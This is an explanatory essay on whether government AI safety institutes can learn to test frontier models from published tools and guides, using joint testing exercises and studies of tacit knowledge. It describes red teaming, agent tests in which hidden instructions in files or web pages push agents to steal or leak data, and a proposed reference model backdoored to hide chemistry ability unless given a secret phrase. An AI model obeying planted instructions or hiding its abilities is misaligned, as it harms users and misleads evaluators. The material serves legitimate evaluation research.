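# Can the ability to test AI models for safety be transferred to new national institutes through published methods?

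## What would it mean to transfer the ability to test AI models?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build. Its staff measure what a model can do, look for ways it could cause serious harm, and report their findings to ministers and often to the developer. Some of these bodies have "security" or "standards" in their names instead of "safety", but they do much the same work.

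Britain set up the first national institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that officials could not make effective policy on AI without understanding it better, and that tests touching on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that there was "no playbook" for such a body. Over that year, its staff tested 16 models, using test suites that had taken thousands of hours to build. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

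Other governments soon followed. At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, several signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024): Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later they dropped "safety" from the name, and the group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement. The American member is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its head resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Collins reported in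 *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026), and in November Euronews described the post as empty in *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

Several institutes are very new. In May 2026 the Australian Government still described its own as "currently being established", and Germany decided to create one only on 8 June 2026. The German institute starts as a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing agencies, the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). New institutes have often had British help (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister offered more, opening the "capabilities and expertise" of Britain's own institute to other countries (Prime Minister's Office,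 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Capabilities in the form of code are easy to hand over, but it is much less clear whether expertise can be transferred as easily.

### Evaluation, red teaming and interpretability

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one common format, taken from hacking competitions, testers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and tell the model to find it. They build a scaffold around the model, which is software that lets it use tools, act in steps and recover from errors. A program can score the attempt by checking whether the model returns the right text. When answers are open-ended, testers usually have a second AI model, called a judge model, mark them using a scheme written by experts. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes both formats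 and adds that the institute's staff calibrate their judge models against scores from human experts.

Red teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. At the British institute, an expert may ask the model for help with each step of a specific crime, or start from a loose goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model will go towards it. The tester chooses each message based on the last reply, so two testers with the same instructions can have quite different conversations with the model. The work is slow, and the institute's testers usually try each scenario only once.

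Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. In a simple interpretability task, researchers feed a model several hundred statements, half of them true and half false, and record the numbers that its internal layers produce for each one. They then fit a small statistical classifier to separate true from false using only those numbers, and test it on new statements. If it still works, they may have found an internal signal of truth, which they could read even when the model writes something false. But they may instead have found a signal for something that merely correlated with truth in their examples, such as how familiar the statements were, and it is hard to tell which.

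### What anyone can download

A large and growing amount of material for testing models is free. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. The institute has also published a set of sealed environments for testing models that can run code, because such models might damage the machine they run on. Another of its packages, Inspect Cyber, lets a researcher create a hacking test from two configuration files, one for the test and one for the computers it needs. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a comparable tool, Moonshot, which includes many public tests.

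In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the steps from choosing a test to debugging it. The guide builds on AI 800-2, a longer document from the US standards agency NIST. It also refers readers to a starter kit from Singapore, a protocol for testing AI agents from the research group METR, and advice from the think tank RAND on studies of how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. A month earlier, the British AI Security Institute had published a playbook. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes it as a guide to the infrastructure behind the tests, such as somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and enough computing power to host the largest open models.

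The coverage is uneven, though. The Network's guide covers existing tests that a program or a judge model can score. It excludes building tests, interpreting results, and red teaming. It neither covers interpretability nor lists it as an exclusion, and a newcomer to that field has to rely mainly on research papers and their accompanying code.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute recommends openness by default, but withholding datasets with dangerous content, such as questions about weapons; findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker; and enough of each test set to stop developers from training on the answers. It would share successful attacks only with trusted parties, such as the model's developer or other members of the Network. The worked examples that would teach a beginner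 the most about red teaming are therefore the least likely to be public.

### Four levels of ability

Secrecy and tacit knowledge are two reasons why a published method may not be enough. Tacit knowledge is ability that people gain through practice or personal contact and have not written down, or cannot. A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but most people learn what that feels like by kneading it beside someone who already knows.

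Whether testing can be transferred is too vague a question to answer, because an institute can be good at one part of testing and unable to do another. The parts include rerunning a published test and getting the same result, adapting that test to a new model or language, designing a new test for a new risk, and producing results that developers and governments accept.

Rerunning a test is often easy, but institutes need to define what counts as the same result. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range in which its score would fall on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 is not clearly better. Two institutes that give the same model the same 100 questions should get closer scores than that interval suggests, because the choice of questions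 no longer adds variation. Their scores can still differ because of randomness in the model's answers and differences in set-up, and these causes can be hard to find. The Network warns that answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero, and that two cloud providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different abilities. It advises comparing a small first run with published scores and investigating any large gap.

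Adapting a test takes more judgement. A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another, and the low score then reflects the prompt. Testers therefore vary prompts, tools and the number of attempts to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. In doing so, they may tune everything to the particular questions in the test. To prevent this, the Network recommends keeping three separate sets of questions, with perhaps two to five for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. That rule is easy to write down and follow, but it is harder to write down how to tell when a model could do better. Testing in a new language also requires someone who reads that language to check the marking, because a judge model that marks English answers well may mark Swahili ones badly.

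Designing a test for a new risk is a different job. In the British institute's account, it starts with risk modelling, in which staff trace how a model's abilities could lead to real harm, often using highly sensitive information about who might cause it and how. A direct test may be too dangerous to run, so staff look for a harmless substitute task and need domain experts to confirm that it is a valid one. Experts also write the marking scheme, and staff adjust the judge model's instructions until it applies the scheme properly. Staff then measure how people or other models do on the same tasks. They write up the method and a draft report before the model to be tested arrives, because there may be little time afterwards.

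Suppose a new institute downloads Inspect, runs a published set of hacking tasks on an open model, and matches the published score. Its government then asks whether the next generation of models could help a criminal gang break into the software that controls the country's water pumps. There may well be no public test for that. To build one, the institute would need people who know how the pumps work and which gangs might attack them, a safe replica to test on, and a view on what score should worry a minister. It would not have gained any of these by reproducing the published result. Inspect Cyber would reduce the programming to two configuration files, but the staff would still have to know what to put in them.

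Acceptance of an institute's findings depends partly on people outside it. A careful report changes little if the developer distrusts the testers or the government does not know what to do with it. Good reporting helps, which according to the Canadian institute means stating the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. But the British institute also wants things that only a developer can provide, including a version of the model without its safeguards and regular talks with the company's own testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on goodwill.

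### Software or craft?

People who work on this tend to lean towards one of two expectations. The first is that testing is software, so once somebody has worked out a test, others can copy it for free, and when one user fixes a bug, every user gets the fix. There is real evidence for this view. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, gave up its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments use it too, and the British institute now invites organisations to use the playbook for "building their own AISI". A country that starts in 2026 can skip much of the work that took Britain thousands of hours in 2024.

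The other expectation is that testing is a craft, which people learn by working beside those who already practise it. Governments have often acted as if they believed this. The April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States provided for "expert talent transfers", according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, and the May 2026 agreement between Britain and Australia provides for staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The playbook's announcement describes much of the work around evaluations as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch" by each serious team. The British institute's early account of its methods ranked its tests by depth, starting with automated tests that took a few days. If these found something worrying, staff moved on to hand-tuned elicitation and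 then to full expert red teaming, which could take several weeks. The automated tests are the easiest to copy, but the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

None of this evidence is strong. Apollo Research and METR were skilled evaluators before they used Inspect, so their experience shows that the tool saves experts time, but not that it makes anyone an expert. Staff exchanges prove little because governments like to put them in agreements for diplomatic reasons. A team may also have left its work undocumented because it was busy, in which case a better playbook would solve the problem.

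The two expectations lead to different predictions. If testing is software, institutes that run the same code on the same model should get the same results regardless of who runs it, and a new institute with enough computing power should soon match an experienced one. If testing is a craft, results should vary with the tester even when the written method is identical, and they should vary most in red teaming and the design of new tests. Both expectations could also be partly right, if rerunning existing tests is close to pure software and designing new ones is close to pure craft.

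## What happened when several institutes ran the same test?

In October and November 2024, shortly before the Network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public questions on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise. The teams knew that strong models already scored near the top on some of these tests. They accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together, not to find out anything new about the model. Their technical staff met every week and recorded the settings they chose.

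### The mathematics test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Most are for training models, and 1,319 are set aside for testing. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The US institute reported that the model got 96.4% of the test problems right, the UK reported 94.8%, and Singapore reported 89.9%.

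Chance doesn't explain the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.8 percentage points for Singapore and 0.5 for the United States. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or just under 1 point, so the gap is between six and seven standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries. Even this overstates the role of chance, because the calculation treats each institute's questions as a separate random draw, but both institutes used the same questions. Singapore's software marked about 86 more answers wrong than the American software did.

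The teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found two causes. One was the parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. For example, a parser written to match "42" may reject "$42.00". The other was the limit on output length, which can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so the model could solve about 83 of the problems that Singapore had first counted as failures. Britain's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because its team had used different worked examples.

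This episode partly supports both expectations about testing. The faults were ordinary software faults, and fixing them brought Singapore's score into line with the other two. But 89.9% is a believable score, and Singapore might never have looked for a fault without seeing the other results. The written method couldn't have helped much to reveal the faults, since Singapore and the United States were doing the same thing on paper.

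An institute working alone would have had to find the problem another way. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises comparing a small first run with published scores, but this probably wouldn't have revealed the problem if the run had only five questions. The faults spoiled about 6.3% of Singapore's answers, so the chance that five questions would all be unaffected is 0.937 to the fifth power, or 72%. With 50 questions the chance falls to 4%, though somebody would still have to read the answers to see that the software was rejecting good ones. The guide also recommends larger trial runs and reading transcripts, and an institute that followed all of its advice would have had a much better chance of finding the problem.

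The three teams exchanged mostly files. If the publisher of a test also released the complete logs of a good run, a newcomer could compare them with its own logs, question by question, without meeting anyone. That wouldn't replace an experienced colleague, but it would have exposed this error.

### When nobody has made a mistake

The same three institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that invents one loses marks. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The US institute got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3.

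This time the teams had chosen different prompts on purpose, so there was no bug to fix. The Americans told the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning, although Singapore added four examples. The American score is better evidence of what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, and the British score is better evidence of what it does with a plain one. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompts. That seems to me the right way to measure, but it won't satisfy a minister who wants one number.

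The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the worked examples in the prompt were in English for every language, which may explain part of the gap.

### Who ran the tests in 2025

The Network's second exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025, focused on language. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members produced 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages and used them to test whether two open models kept to their safety rules on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Separately, the UK tested one of the models on hacking tasks. The members agreed on prompts and software for the hacking tests beforehand, which let them avoid much of the checking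 that the pilot had needed afterwards.

The third exercise, which the Network published in July 2025, tested AI agents, meaning models that use tools and act in steps. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

Long lists of countries appear on both exercises, but the countries did very different jobs.

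| Exercise | Who ran the tests | What other members did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, though only the US ran the multilingual test | Gave input and discussed the findings |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, in all ten languages; Australia and Japan also ran one language each | Translated prompts and checked the marking |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | France supplied a test; Japan and South Korea translated; several members analysed logs |
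| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Translated tasks and marked the agents' behaviour; Kenya wrote ten new tasks |
| Hacking, July 2025 | UK, European Commission and Australia | Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis |

Taking part in a joint test doesn't show that an institute can run one by itself. In the fraud and leaks part, Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the others the results with instructions for marking them. The other members did skilled work, and Kenya wrote ten tasks, which is evidence that its team can write a test as well as mark one. But most of them did not have to set up the model, write the scaffold or find out why a run had crashed.

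A country's contribution to a joint test can also include work by people outside its institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that Australia relied on researchers from five outside organisations for the language exercise, including the national science agency's data unit and a university. This is a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but it makes the exercise a poor guide to what the Australian government could do with its own staff. The hacking tests of July 2025 are better evidence of hands-on ability, at least for the three members that ran them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) emphasises that the AI Office was one of the three.

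### How good was the marking?

In the tests for fraud and leaks, each model attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the agent could carelessly leak something. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in about 23%. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be noise.

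Marking added a larger uncertainty. Two judge models and people who knew the language assessed what the agents had done. Depending on the language, the people disagreed with one judge on 15–36% of tasks and with the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. When an agent began a harmful job and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that downloaded the judge's instructions and trusted its marks would therefore be most misled in these languages, where it would also have the fewest other results for comparison.

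The human markers weren't a perfect standard either. They sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful, and some were quicker than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. The judge's first instructions described only ways to fail, and it flagged some successful runs as failures until the team rewrote the instructions.

Interpreting the results also took judgement. On leaks of sensitive information, Model B scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that marked the Farsi runs concluded that this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. They reached this conclusion by noticing how often the agent had tried to do the harmful thing and failed, which the score did not show.

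### Broken tests and misleading settings

In the hacking part of the third exercise, the UK, the European Commission and Australia tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on two public sets of hacking tasks. They ran each task ten times, then changed one setting at a time.

Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to read ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet. The test environment couldn't find the address, although a person could open the file in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten times. On the easier of the two sets, a keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. An automated scan of the transcripts also found failed internet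 connections in almost all of the 40 or so hard tasks and very few of the easy ones, so some of the hard tasks may have been hard partly because the connection was missing. Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways and that a stronger model would probably have done so, but they accept that the scores may be too low.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a new institute by seeing whether it can match a published score. An institute that downloads the task with the misnamed file will get the same wrong score as everyone else.

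The settings mattered less than the teams expected. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no clear effect on success after a statistical model adjusted for other differences. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one of the two models. Model E's average score on the easier set fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models, but its detailed results point to Model E.) This is probably because Model F had two other settings that limited its randomness, so the same temperature didn't produce the same randomness in both models.

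Doubling the limit on how much text Model E could produce made almost no difference, even though the model had reached the limit in 81% of its failures on the harder set. The transcripts showed that the extra room didn't help because the model often kept repeating the same plan after it had failed. A tester who looked only at the totals would have blamed the limit and paid for twice as much computing.

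Seah and colleagues wrote these lessons down. They advise trying out settings on a few tasks first, setting the text limit beyond the point where more text stops helping, and checking that every task can be solved. A newcomer can start with that advice instead of learning it by trial and error. But the next faulty task will have a different fault, and someone will have to recognise it.

### Two institutes, one plan, separate software

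South Korea and Singapore later ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a written plan is enough. They agreed on a set of everyday office tasks for AI agents and how to mark them, then each built its own software to run them. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing a note about whether to sue that company. They measured how often an agent did the whole job correctly and leaked nothing.

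The Singaporean and South Korean institutes got very different results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported the first results in January. The best model was fully correct and fully safe in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and 8.2% of South Korea's. With about 110 runs each, that gap is nearly six standard errors. The institutes attributed it to differences in set-up and scaffolding. Both ranked the three models in the same order, though.

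They then refined the tasks and tested different models, and Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) reported the results in June in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of South Korea's. This was the largest of six such gaps, but with 60 runs on each side it is only about 2.6 standard errors wide, so chance may have contributed. It also does not show an improvement since January, because both the models and the tasks had changed.

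Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. If a run has to meet ten separate conditions and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, it will meet all ten in about 60% of runs. At 90% per condition, it will do so in only 35%. Small differences in set-up can therefore produce large differences in the headline score. The gap was much smaller when each condition was scored separately, with Model B's correctness at 91.3% in Singapore and 85.6% in South Korea. The institutes also nearly agreed on its safety, finding no leaks in 100% and 98.3% of runs.

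Even so, the choice of software could change which model looked best. On Singapore's tasks, Model B had the most fully correct runs of the three models when Singapore ran the tests, and the fewest when South Korea ran them.

The institutes in Singapore and South Korea used the same models, marking conditions and judge model. But Singapore's agent talked directly to a simulated user, while South Korea's had to call a tool to ask the user a question. South Korea connected some tasks to live services, where Singapore used imitations. They also set different limits on how long a run could last. The institutes deliberately kept these differences to see whether they mattered, so it would be unfair to call either result a mistake.

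If South Korea had run Singapore's code, the scores would probably have been much closer. Code settles hundreds of small choices that a written plan leaves open, and this is the best argument for sharing it. The drawback is that everyone then makes the same choices, including the bad ones, and nobody finds out how much the scores depended on them.

### What the institutes have agreed since

According to NIST (2026), the American centre hosted a meeting of the Network in San Diego in December 2025. The following February, the members set out what they had agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Several follow closely from the joint exercises: evaluators should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, report the uncertainty in their results, and check transcripts even when money is short. Members couldn't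 agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

The guide that followed in July turns some of this into instructions. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. With records like these, the pilot teams could have found Singapore's faults faster. However, the guide doesn't cover tests of agents, where the institutes' results have differed most. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

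### What would prove that an institute is competent?

None of these exercises aimed to grade the institutes. Other fields do grade their laboratories, and have had a long time to work out how. A hospital laboratory may measure blood sugar with a published method, but doctors still need to know whether that laboratory gets the right answer.

The usual check is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories without telling them the expected result. Each laboratory measures its sample as it would a patient's and reports back by a deadline. National measurement institutes run a similar interlaboratory comparison when they pass the same metal weight from country to country and compare their readings. In the United States, clinical laboratories must pass proficiency tests for many of the measurements they offer, and the rules forbid them to discuss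 their results with one another before the deadline. The pilot's weekly meetings would have broken that rule. Although they were a good way to solve problems together, they made it hard to tell what each institute could do alone.

The organiser turns each result into a score:

z = (result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The allowed standard deviation reflects how much error is tolerable for the purpose. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a z between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and anything further out means the laboratory should find out what went wrong.

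Suppose an organiser had graded the first GSM8K results with an allowed standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The z-scores depend on the assigned value:

| Assigned value | Singapore (89.9%) | UK (94.8%) | US (96.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3%, midway between the US score and Singapore's corrected score | −6.4 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| 94.8%, the median of the three first results | −4.9 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
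| 93.7%, the mean of the three first results | −3.8 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

Singapore fails in every row, so even with a crude scheme it would have known to look for a fault. But the first row uses a value that nobody knew until after the debugging. With only three participants, Singapore's error lowered the average enough that the United States gets a warning in the last row, although its software had no known fault.

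A blood-testing scheme can often avoid this problem. The organiser can add a known amount of glucose to the sample, or ask a reference laboratory with a more accurate method to measure it. AI testing usually has neither option. Nobody set Llama's mathematical ability to a known level, and no institute has a recognised method that is better than the others'. Averaging the participants' results fails when they share a mistake, as with the misnamed file. For SQuAD2.0, the institutes would first have to agree on what they were measuring, because a better prompt raises the score and nobody knows how much more an even better prompt would raise it.

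A reference model, in which the organiser has planted a known property, could supply the missing value. For example, an organiser could train an open model to answer chemistry questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and record its score with the phrase. Institutes would receive the model but not the phrase, and try to get the best score they could. The recorded score would serve as the assigned value, and an institute that scored far below it would know it had missed an ability the model had. Researchers have tried a related idea in auditing games, where teams look for a hidden flaw in a model.

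A fair test would need several models, including some that had not been tampered with, since an institute that flags every model is no use either. If an organiser sent out ten models and asked which had been tampered with, an institute that tossed a coin for each would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Rare behaviour would need more care, because even a competent tester could miss it. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a tester who holds 100 has a 13% chance of never seeing it.

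The main weakness is that a planted property may not resemble a natural one. Training a model to hide its ability in chemistry could leave traces that a model with an ordinary blind spot would lack, or could hide the ability more thoroughly than testers will see in practice. The organiser would also have to confirm that the property was there, and could not reuse a model once the answer had leaked. Passing would show that an institute can find the kinds of problem organisers know how to plant.

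As an easier first step, an organiser could take a working copy of a public test, break the parser or set the output limit too low, and ask each institute to work alone and explain why the score looks wrong. The organiser would know the right answer in advance, and the pilot has already shown that skill at diagnosing such faults matters.

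## Why can a written method fail to pass on a skill?

In the 2024 pilot's mathematics test, the Singaporean and American institutes had the same written method but got different scores. Laboratory scientists have long had this kind of trouble.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve a quarter as tight. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and it wouldn't help a child learning to ride.

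Polanyi wrote mainly about what an individual knows, while the sociologist Harry Collins was more interested in how ability passes between groups. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) counts as tacit both what scientists cannot put into words and what they have not put into words. A better manual can supply what scientists have merely left out, but a new institute needs a teacher to learn the rest.

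### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser. Gas lasers produce more power at higher pressure, but higher pressure also makes the electric current tend to jump through the gas in a narrow arc when it needs to spread out evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it, so that each pulse ended before an arc could form. The laboratory kept this "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser secret for two years and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

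In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and checking grant applications and citations. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the British had got their information.

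Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. The teacher also had to have built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

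Some of this was due to rivalry. University scientists worried that bigger laboratories would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough information for someone else to repeat the work.

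But complete honesty wouldn't have solved the problem, because the experts didn't always know which details mattered. The laser needed a large capacitor to store electric charge. A circuit diagram shows the capacitor joined to the upper electrode by a line, but not how long the lead should be. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people who worked from the diagram naturally put this heavy object on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. A lead's inductance L limits how fast the current can rise, to a rate of at most V/L at voltage V. A long lead has a high inductance, so the current rose too slowly and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have copied it.

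The electrodes caused the opposite problem. The laboratory that designed them supplied equations for their curved shape, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory couldn't achieve that precision, and Collins estimated that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to another British group, which had filed the shapes roughly from templates. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both kinds of electrode worked perfectly. The equations were about as explicit as knowledge can be, but they didn't include how much error the laser would tolerate.

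Personal contact took up a lot of time for the people who already had the skill. One of the inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands for conference appearances and lectures had stopped his own development work for a full year. The British government laboratory that taught most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased. Britain's AI Security Institute could face the same problem if many governments accept the prime minister's offer of its expertise.

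### The Q of sapphire

Collins's later case was the measurement of a crystal's quality factor, or Q. A struck crystal rings like a bell, and Q measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the ringing falls to half its original size after about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. Physicists designing detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from violent cosmic events, wanted mirrors with a very high Q because a high-Q material keeps its own vibrations within a narrow band of frequencies, where they are less likely to drown out the signal.

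Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire, but nobody outside Moscow could get above about 50 million. The crystals rang at about 40,000 vibrations a second, so the ringing should have taken about 37 minutes to halve. In the best Western experiments it took less than five. Nobody matched the Russian result for about 20 years, although Western groups spent only part of that time trying. Some of them doubted the result, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals from military research. The Russians did nothing to clear this up.

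To measure Q, experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder in a vacuum chamber by a thread looped around its middle and clamped at both ends above it. They make the crystal vibrate with an electric field, switch off the field, and track the vibrations with a laser. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, so poor technique usually makes Q look too low and rarely too high. Many tests of AI ability have the same bias, because a badly written prompt or a broken parser makes a model look less able than it is.

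In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They failed to measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group hung it in 20 different ways without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they finally emailed him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had told them.

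That could easily have ended the collaboration. But the Glasgow physicists had watched the Russians work and were sure the Russians were careful and honest, so they carried on. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire and spent 90 hours in the laboratory with them in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q of over 100 million, the first time anyone in the West had done so. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which made it unlikely that the secret had been in the Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russians present.

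### Five kinds of knowledge that pass through contact

Collins divides what people can learn on a visit like this into five kinds.

*Concealed knowledge* is what experts keep to themselves, or leave out because a journal has no room for it. The Glasgow group used to pump air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a vacuum ten to a hundred times worse, except in the final run. A published paper probably wouldn't mention the vacuum used in trial runs, so its readers wouldn't learn that they could save more than an hour on each one.

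*Mismatched salience* occurs when the expert and the learner pay attention to different details. The expert doesn't realise that something needs saying, and the learner doesn't know to ask. In Glasgow, the threads were about as long as those planned for a full-size detector. Checkhov made his as short as possible. A stretched thread has resonant frequencies of its own, and if one of them is close to the crystal's frequency, the thread drains energy from the crystal. These frequencies are further apart in a short thread, so an accidental match is less likely. The Russians' book contained a drawing of a very short thread, but readers could easily have thought it was only a sketch. (Collins says that both the vacuum and the thread length could belong to either of these first two kinds.)

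*Ostensive knowledge* is what people can learn by seeing, feeling or having someone point to it, but not from words or pictures. For example, the thread needs a film of grease where it touches the crystal. The Russians' book mentioned this and suggested pork fat. Too much grease lets the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick and slip, but there are no exact words for the right amount. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

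*Unrecognised knowledge* covers things that experts do correctly without realising that they matter. A learner may pick up such a habit without either the learner or the expert noticing. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found by trial and error that some people's skin worked very well, some only now and then, and some not at all because it was too dry. They began noting in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used. By then they knew that the source of the grease mattered, and could have put it in a paper.

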